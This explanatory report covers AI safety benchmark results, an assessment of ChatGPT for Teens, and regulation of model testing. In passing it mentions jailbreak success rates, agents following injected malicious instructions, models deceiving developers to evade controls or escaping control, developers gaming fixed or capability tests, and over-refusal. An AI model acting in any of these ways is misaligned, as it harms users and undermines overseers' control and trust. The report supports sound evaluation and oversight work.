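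Across the outside tests, models generally differ a great deal, and open-weight models tend to do worse. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports this pattern in Gray Swan's results. In a small MLCommons study of prompts combining images and text, the rate of unsafe responses was below 1% for commercial systems but as high as 14% for open ones. Some of the gap may come from classifiers that commercial services include, which a buyer could add to an open-weight model.

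Agreement between tests is weaker evidence when the tests have a common origin. Gray Swan is a partner in the risk taxonomy that Artificial Analysis launched with its index, and Gray Swan's five general risk areas closely match that taxonomy. The two organisations use different prompts, but a harm that the taxonomy leaves out could be missing from both sets of tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and recommend that designers map what a benchmark can't measure as well as what it can.

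An outside score can differ from the developer's because one counts refusals and the other counts safe responses, or because the model was tested with different safeguards. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on FAR.AI's leaderboard than in the test OpenAI ran without classifiers.

In biology, these reasons can be hard to tell apart. In OpenAI's September jailbreak test, GPT-6 Astra failed 1.8% of the severe prompts and GPT-6 Sol failed 18.7%. In Gray Swan's test of their successors, the gap almost disappeared, with 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI may have improved the Sol model, as its October update suggests, or Gray Swan's attacks may have been less effective against Sol in particular. If Gray Swan tested the models with classifiers on, the classifiers could also have hidden a difference between the models themselves. A customer using the same service that Gray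 Swan tested can rely on the result without knowing which explanation is right, but a customer with permission to switch off the classifiers can't.

Some older tests no longer separate the models well. Stanford HAI found that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a group of five public tests. If the score were simply the rate of safe responses, a model at the bottom of that range would fail five times as often as one at the top. But the score is an average that combines social bias, harmful requests and over-refusal, so a buyer needs the separate scores to know what the difference means.

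### Testing a product: ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. Common Sense Media, a US group that rates technology for families, had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. Its researchers repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October by the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

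Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that it generally didn't give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It also encouraged teenagers more often than before to talk to a trusted adult. Tom Siegel, who led the research, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that answers in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance.

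Other results got worse. Clinical reviewers identified the prompts that called for a crisis resource. The share of ChatGPT's responses to these prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The institute also says ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals after the launch. That figure must use a broader definition of a referral, since 77% of the responses didn't name a hotline. Neither source gives the number of prompts behind these rates, but ten-point drops would be statistically significant with about 180 prompts in each round, even without pairing the prompts across rounds.

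Many of the other failures were in parts of the product that a test of the model would never reach:

| Finding | Part of the product | Would a model test show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer responses named a hotline | The model and its instructions | Yes, if graders looked for a hotline |
| ChatGPT still talked like a friend | The model and its instructions | Yes |
| Parents got no alerts from new linked accounts | Account linking and alerts | No |
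| Adult accounts never switched to teen mode | Age prediction | No |
| Teenagers could leave Study Hours by deleting "@study" | Interface | No |

A model could get a perfect score in every under-18 category, and a parent using the product could still be unaware that their child is in crisis. A product can also be safer than its model if a classifier blocks responses that the model would have given.

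OpenAI disputed the results. Its strongest objection was that linking a parent's account to a teenager's takes several hours, and that most of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as calling the findings "inaccurate" for this reason. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. The researchers did receive four alerts, all from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

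Those four alerts fit both explanations, because the older accounts had a history as well as time to finish linking. A fairer test would be to link new accounts and wait two days before starting the conversations. Siegel's reply suggests that the delay wasn't the whole problem, but "several" accounts is a small sample. OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests, and a parent who set up the controls during a crisis could have wrongly assumed that they worked immediately.

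To test age prediction, the institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. OpenAI says its system may need up to two weeks and gives users some extra protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the system fails, but it showed that a 13-year-old could spend at least a week without the full teen protections.

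OpenAI also said that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18. Both sides could be right if OpenAI was counting displays. For example, if the number of crisis conversations rose from 1,000 to 1,500 while the share with a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, displays would still rise from 330 to 345. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared. In the dispute about Study Hours, both sides agree on what happens. OpenAI says it deliberately made Study Hours easy to leave, so a school has to decide whether that suits its pupils.

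Another limitation of the institute's before-and-after design is that OpenAI changed both ChatGPT's models and its teen features in August, so a new model could have caused some of the declines. OpenAI needs to know which change was responsible in order to fix the problem, but parents don't. The institute takes money from the technology industry, including OpenAI, and says it keeps full editorial control. Its rating was harsh, so there is little sign that the funding softened its conclusions.

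OpenAI's own August results for users under 18 look more favourable in places. The score for eating disorders rose sharply with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't contradict the institute's findings, because a response can comply with OpenAI's eating disorder policy without mentioning a hotline. The two sources agree more closely on emotional reliance. OpenAI's score fell slightly, and the institute found that answers to teenagers who treated ChatGPT as a friend were no better after the launch.

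### Running a small test

A buyer can learn a lot from 100 or 200 well-chosen prompts. A school might use anonymised questions from pupils, difficult cases written by its counsellor, and harmless questions on sensitive parts of the syllabus. The tester should enter them through the product that pupils will use, with the same type of account, instructions and settings. If the product has alerts or time limits, the tester should try those too, after checking how long they take to start working.

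People with relevant training should judge the responses. MLCommons asked psychiatric specialists at Stanford to review responses about suicide and self-harm because ordinary annotators may miss unacceptable ones. Reviewers should also read some of the responses that passed. In MLCommons' study of images, some open systems seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request, and a more capable model with the same training might comply.

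If possible, the tester should run each difficult prompt several times and record how many prompts make the product fail at least once. For an agent, the tester should use dummy accounts and check the log of its actions as well as its final message.

It helps to set the standard in advance, as Common Sense Media did with its 95% threshold for severe harms. A small test can't show that a product meets a very strict standard, because a product that passes all of 100 prompts could still fail up to about 3% of similar ones. When comparing two products on the same prompts, the buyer should count the prompts that only one of them passed. If the same product failed all of these, there must be at least six for the difference to be statistically significant. With fewer, the buyer can reasonably decide on price or ease of use, unless one of the failures was severe.

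The test will go out of date when the developer updates the model, which may happen without any action by the buyer. GPT-5.5 Instant had two updates within about two months of its release. A buyer who keeps the prompts private and runs them again after each update can see whether a problem has appeared or returned.

### Common mistakes in reading a table

- Treating the failure rate on challenging prompts as the rate in ordinary use. Look for a rate from representative prompts, or measure one in a pilot.
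- Comparing scores from different cards. Use a table that tests both models on the same prompts.
- Seeing 98% and 96% as nearly equal. Subtract both from 100%, which shows that one model fails twice as often.
- Assuming that a higher number is always better. Check whether the test measures safe behaviour, resistance to attack or dangerous skill.
- Reading "no significant difference" as "no difference". Find the number of prompts and work out how large a drop the test could have missed.
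- Choosing the model that refuses most. Read the over-refusal rate for the same subject alongside it.
- Applying a bare model's score to a product, or the reverse. Match the safeguards and instructions in the test to the ones that users will have.
- Taking a missing category as a sign of safety. Ask the developer for a result, or add the subject to your own test.

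## How regulators can use category-level results

The main laws on pre-release testing deal with catastrophic risks. None of the rules below requires a developer to publish a safe-response rate for self-harm, gore or any other everyday category.

| Rule | Risks it covers | What developers report | Who sees it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation | Evaluation results for each risk | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The developer must reduce the risk or hold the model back |
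| California's SB 53 | Mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, from a few causes | A summary of risk assessments and their results | The public | Nothing, unless the developer's own framework requires action |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same | The public and the state | Much the same |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Hacking | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers | Federal agencies | The order doesn't say |

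### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest testing duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

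The Act gives little detail on how to test models, so most of it is in the Safety and Security chapter of the 2025 Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, and may not release a model that exceeds those levels. They must also use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

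The AI Office normally receives the developer's report by the time the model goes on the market. It doesn't approve models in advance, so it will often be judging a decision the developer has already made. The report has to include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these to check the grading themselves, but if a grader is wrong about 10% of responses, five examples have only a 41% chance of including a mistake, compared with 99% for 50 examples.

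Under the code, developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Widespread emotional dependence on chatbots among teenagers could arguably count as one. But the developer is the first to decide whether it does, and a worse score on a self-harm test would not by itself trigger any duty.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must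 involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

California's law doesn't prescribe any tests or require developers to report the number of prompts. A California State Assembly committee analysis called this "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer doesn't follow its own framework. A bad test result therefore has legal consequences only if the framework requires the developer to act on it. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model rated High, so releasing one without them could break the law. A violation would be harder to establish if a company's framework were vaguer.

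Bad test results don't usually count as incidents that a developer must report. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act will be very similar to California's law. The bill that passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state has since replaced that text. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the Act uses California's wording for the duty to publish a framework.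 The Act will cap penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The department's rules could matter more than the text of the act. If the department can specify the form of the disclosures, it could ask for the number of prompts and a confidence interval with each result.

Neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the October 2026 regressions on tests for teenagers. States have mostly dealt with those harms in other bills, such as those on companion chatbots and mental health treatment, as ZwillGen (2025) points out. One of them, California's SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number can rise while the share of crisis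 conversations with a referral falls, as the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens showed, so the law would be more useful if it also required operators to report the number of crisis conversations.

### The US federal government

Federal policy relies on voluntary testing and concentrates on hacking. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking skill and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

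A secret benchmark is difficult for developers to train for, but outsiders can't check the threshold or tell how close a model came to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks.

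The government influenced the release of GPT-5.6 even before the vetting framework existed. OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month when, on 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 companies, all approved by the government. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the phased release was a transitional step because agencies hadn't yet built the framework. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House cleared the full launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI scheduled the launch for 9 July.

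The request was voluntary in form, but it kept a major product from most customers for nearly two weeks. The order's benchmark wasn't due until 1 August, so the model had no official threshold to meet.

The government was concerned about cybersecurity, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) also reported problems in everyday categories. The model scored worse on gore than earlier models, and a simulation of ordinary use predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 50 to 70 responses per 100,000. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low enough for release. The executive order covers neither gore nor sexual content, so agencies following it would have had no reason to object.

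The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give key documents about the framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and said it was still unclear which models it covered.

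In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for independent audits, internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The audits could still be useful if the auditors can see results by category and publish what they find.

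### What government testers do

The main US tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute. Both get access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover major new models before and after release. SEN-X (2026), a news digest, reports that CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

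Government testers ask models questions, give them tasks to carry out as agents, and have scientists examine the models' work. They can draw on expertise that most private testers lack. For the joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the National Security Agency helped NIST with hacking and the National Institutes of Health helped with biology. The testers shared their findings with OpenAI before the release.

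The public doesn't always see the findings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Developers are the only public source for some results. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reported how often the model attacked targets outside the UK institute's hacking exercises.

CAISI has published more about models already on the market. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with several American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The American models were better at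 hacking challenges, so in that comparison the more skilled models were also harder to misuse.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so the test didn't include any protections in DeepSeek's own app. The app may be safer than the results suggest. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so some readers may suspect bias. The 86-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but publishing enough detail for others to repeat the test would answer that suspicion.

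### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

NIST has also published draft advice for anyone who runs such tests. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (January 2026) covers choosing a suitable benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends reporting the uncertainty in a score and limiting claims to what the test can support. The advice is voluntary, but a regulator could make parts of it mandatory.

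A companion paper from February, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of questions they represent. Repeated runs on the 53 extremism prompts can estimate benchmark accuracy precisely, but not generalised accuracy.

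A rule that requires "95% on extremism" has to specify which of these it means. Users will send requests that aren't in the test, so generalised accuracy is the better choice, even though more models would then need a larger test to show that they comply. The paper suggests estimating it with a mixed model, a statistical method that works out each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. This can make better use of the data than a simple average, but the results depend on assumptions that a regulator would need to check.

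### The case for minimum scores

No regulator in these jurisdictions sets a minimum safe-response rate. The best argument for one is that developers now decide whether a score is good enough after they have seen it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna with a score of 0.734 on emotional reliance among teenagers, and there was no outside standard to judge that score against. A minimum would also protect companies that delay a model to fix a regression, which may otherwise lose customers to companies that don't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the public should not have to accept AI's important outputs on faith in institutions, without evidence that others can verify.

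One objection is that developers write their own tests, so a legal minimum would reward those that chose easier prompts.

A regulator can avoid this by having a neutral organisation write the prompts and grade the responses, as MLCommons does for AILuminate. The grader would make mistakes too, so a developer that failed should be able to ask for human reviewers to check a sample. The reviewers could then settle a claim like OpenAI's, that its grader had overreacted to "bro", before the release.

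Developers also have an incentive to train on a fixed test. Keeping the prompts private helps, but a developer that hosts its own model can see every prompt the tester sends. The regulator could run the model on its own computers or forbid the developer to keep the prompts. It could also replace a quarter of the prompts each year and compare scores on the old and new ones. If a model passes 98% of the old prompts and only 91% of equally difficult new ones, its developer has probably trained on the old set, even if by accident. Training on similar material is legitimate if it makes the model safer in general, and scores on the new prompts would show whether it did.

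The third objection is that minimum scores reward refusal. Suppose the law requires safe responses to 95% of harmful requests, and a model responds safely to 93% while helping with 92% of legitimate requests on the same subjects. The developer could comply by making the model so cautious that it helps with only 60% of the legitimate requests. If the law also required models to help with 85% of legitimate requests, the developer would have to teach the model to tell the two kinds apart.

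For self-harm, the legitimate requests should include messages from people in distress who want support, because a refusal could leave someone worse off. A test that used only academic questions about suicide would not show whether a model refuses these messages.

Small test sets would cause trouble as well. To be reasonably sure that a model meets a 95% minimum, a regulator could require the whole 95% Wilson interval to lie at or above it. A model would then have to pass this many prompts:

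| Prompts in the category | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| 53 | Impossible, even with a perfect score |
| 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 964 |

A model with a true pass rate of 98% would almost always qualify if tested on 1,000 prompts. If tested on 100, it would have to pass every prompt to qualify, which would happen only about 13% of the time.

Rules for dangerous skills would need a different design because developers would benefit from low scores. If a government banned models that solved more than half of a set of hacking challenges, a developer could comply by giving its model too little time or poor tools during testing. The US order partly avoids this problem because the government runs the benchmark, and a high score leads to early access for officials rather than a ban.

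Minimum scores make most sense in a few categories where nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, such as sexual content about children or help with weapons of mass destruction. For gory fiction, a minimum score would make the government decide how much gore a story may contain. Requiring developers to publish their results and the number of prompts would be better there, since a school and a novelist can reasonably want different models.

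### When a score could mislead consumers

Consumer law already applies to everyday categories because it covers what a company tells its customers on any subject. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. A company also needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim in its advertising.

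An accurate score can still support a misleading claim. These are invented examples:

| Claim in an advert | What the test found | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Blocks 99% of harmful requests" | 99% with classifiers on | The business buying the model gets it without the classifiers |
| "Safer than ever" | A higher average, with a large drop for teenagers | Parents would take it to cover their children |
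| "Never produces extremist content" | No failures on 53 prompts | The true failure rate could be over 5% |
| "Twice as safe" | Half as many failures on prompts the old model had failed | The choice of prompts favours the new model |

A full explanation in the system card might not help, because few parents will read a long technical document to check an advert. A security specialist who reads the card would be less likely to misunderstand a score than a parent who sees only the score in an advert.

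The FTC's current inquiries could cover claims like these. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed both companies as part of a probe that began in the summer. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, it sent the demands on 14 October, and each runs to more than 50 pages. They cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. With both, investigators can compare what a company knew about its product with what it told the public. They may also see details that a system card leaves out, such as failed responses or staff discussions of a regression.

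A subpoena of this kind is a way to gather evidence and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of publishing a misleading test score. But it had already shown an interest in testing in 2025, when it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor chatbots that children use, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reported.

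At least eight states have gone further and sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking their consumer protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They allege, among other things, that it misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Florida had already sued in June, and PPC Land reports that the complaint quotes a LinkedIn advert promising parents "always-on teen safety protections". The courts have yet to decide these allegations, but the suits show that a promise about the product is easier to challenge than a system card score describing one test, because the promise can be compared with everything the product does.

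Consumer law could also discourage disclosure. A company that publishes a precise score for each category gives a court more to check than one that only calls its model "safe". SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Regulators could give category scores similar protection if the developer states the test conditions and corrects mistakes promptly.
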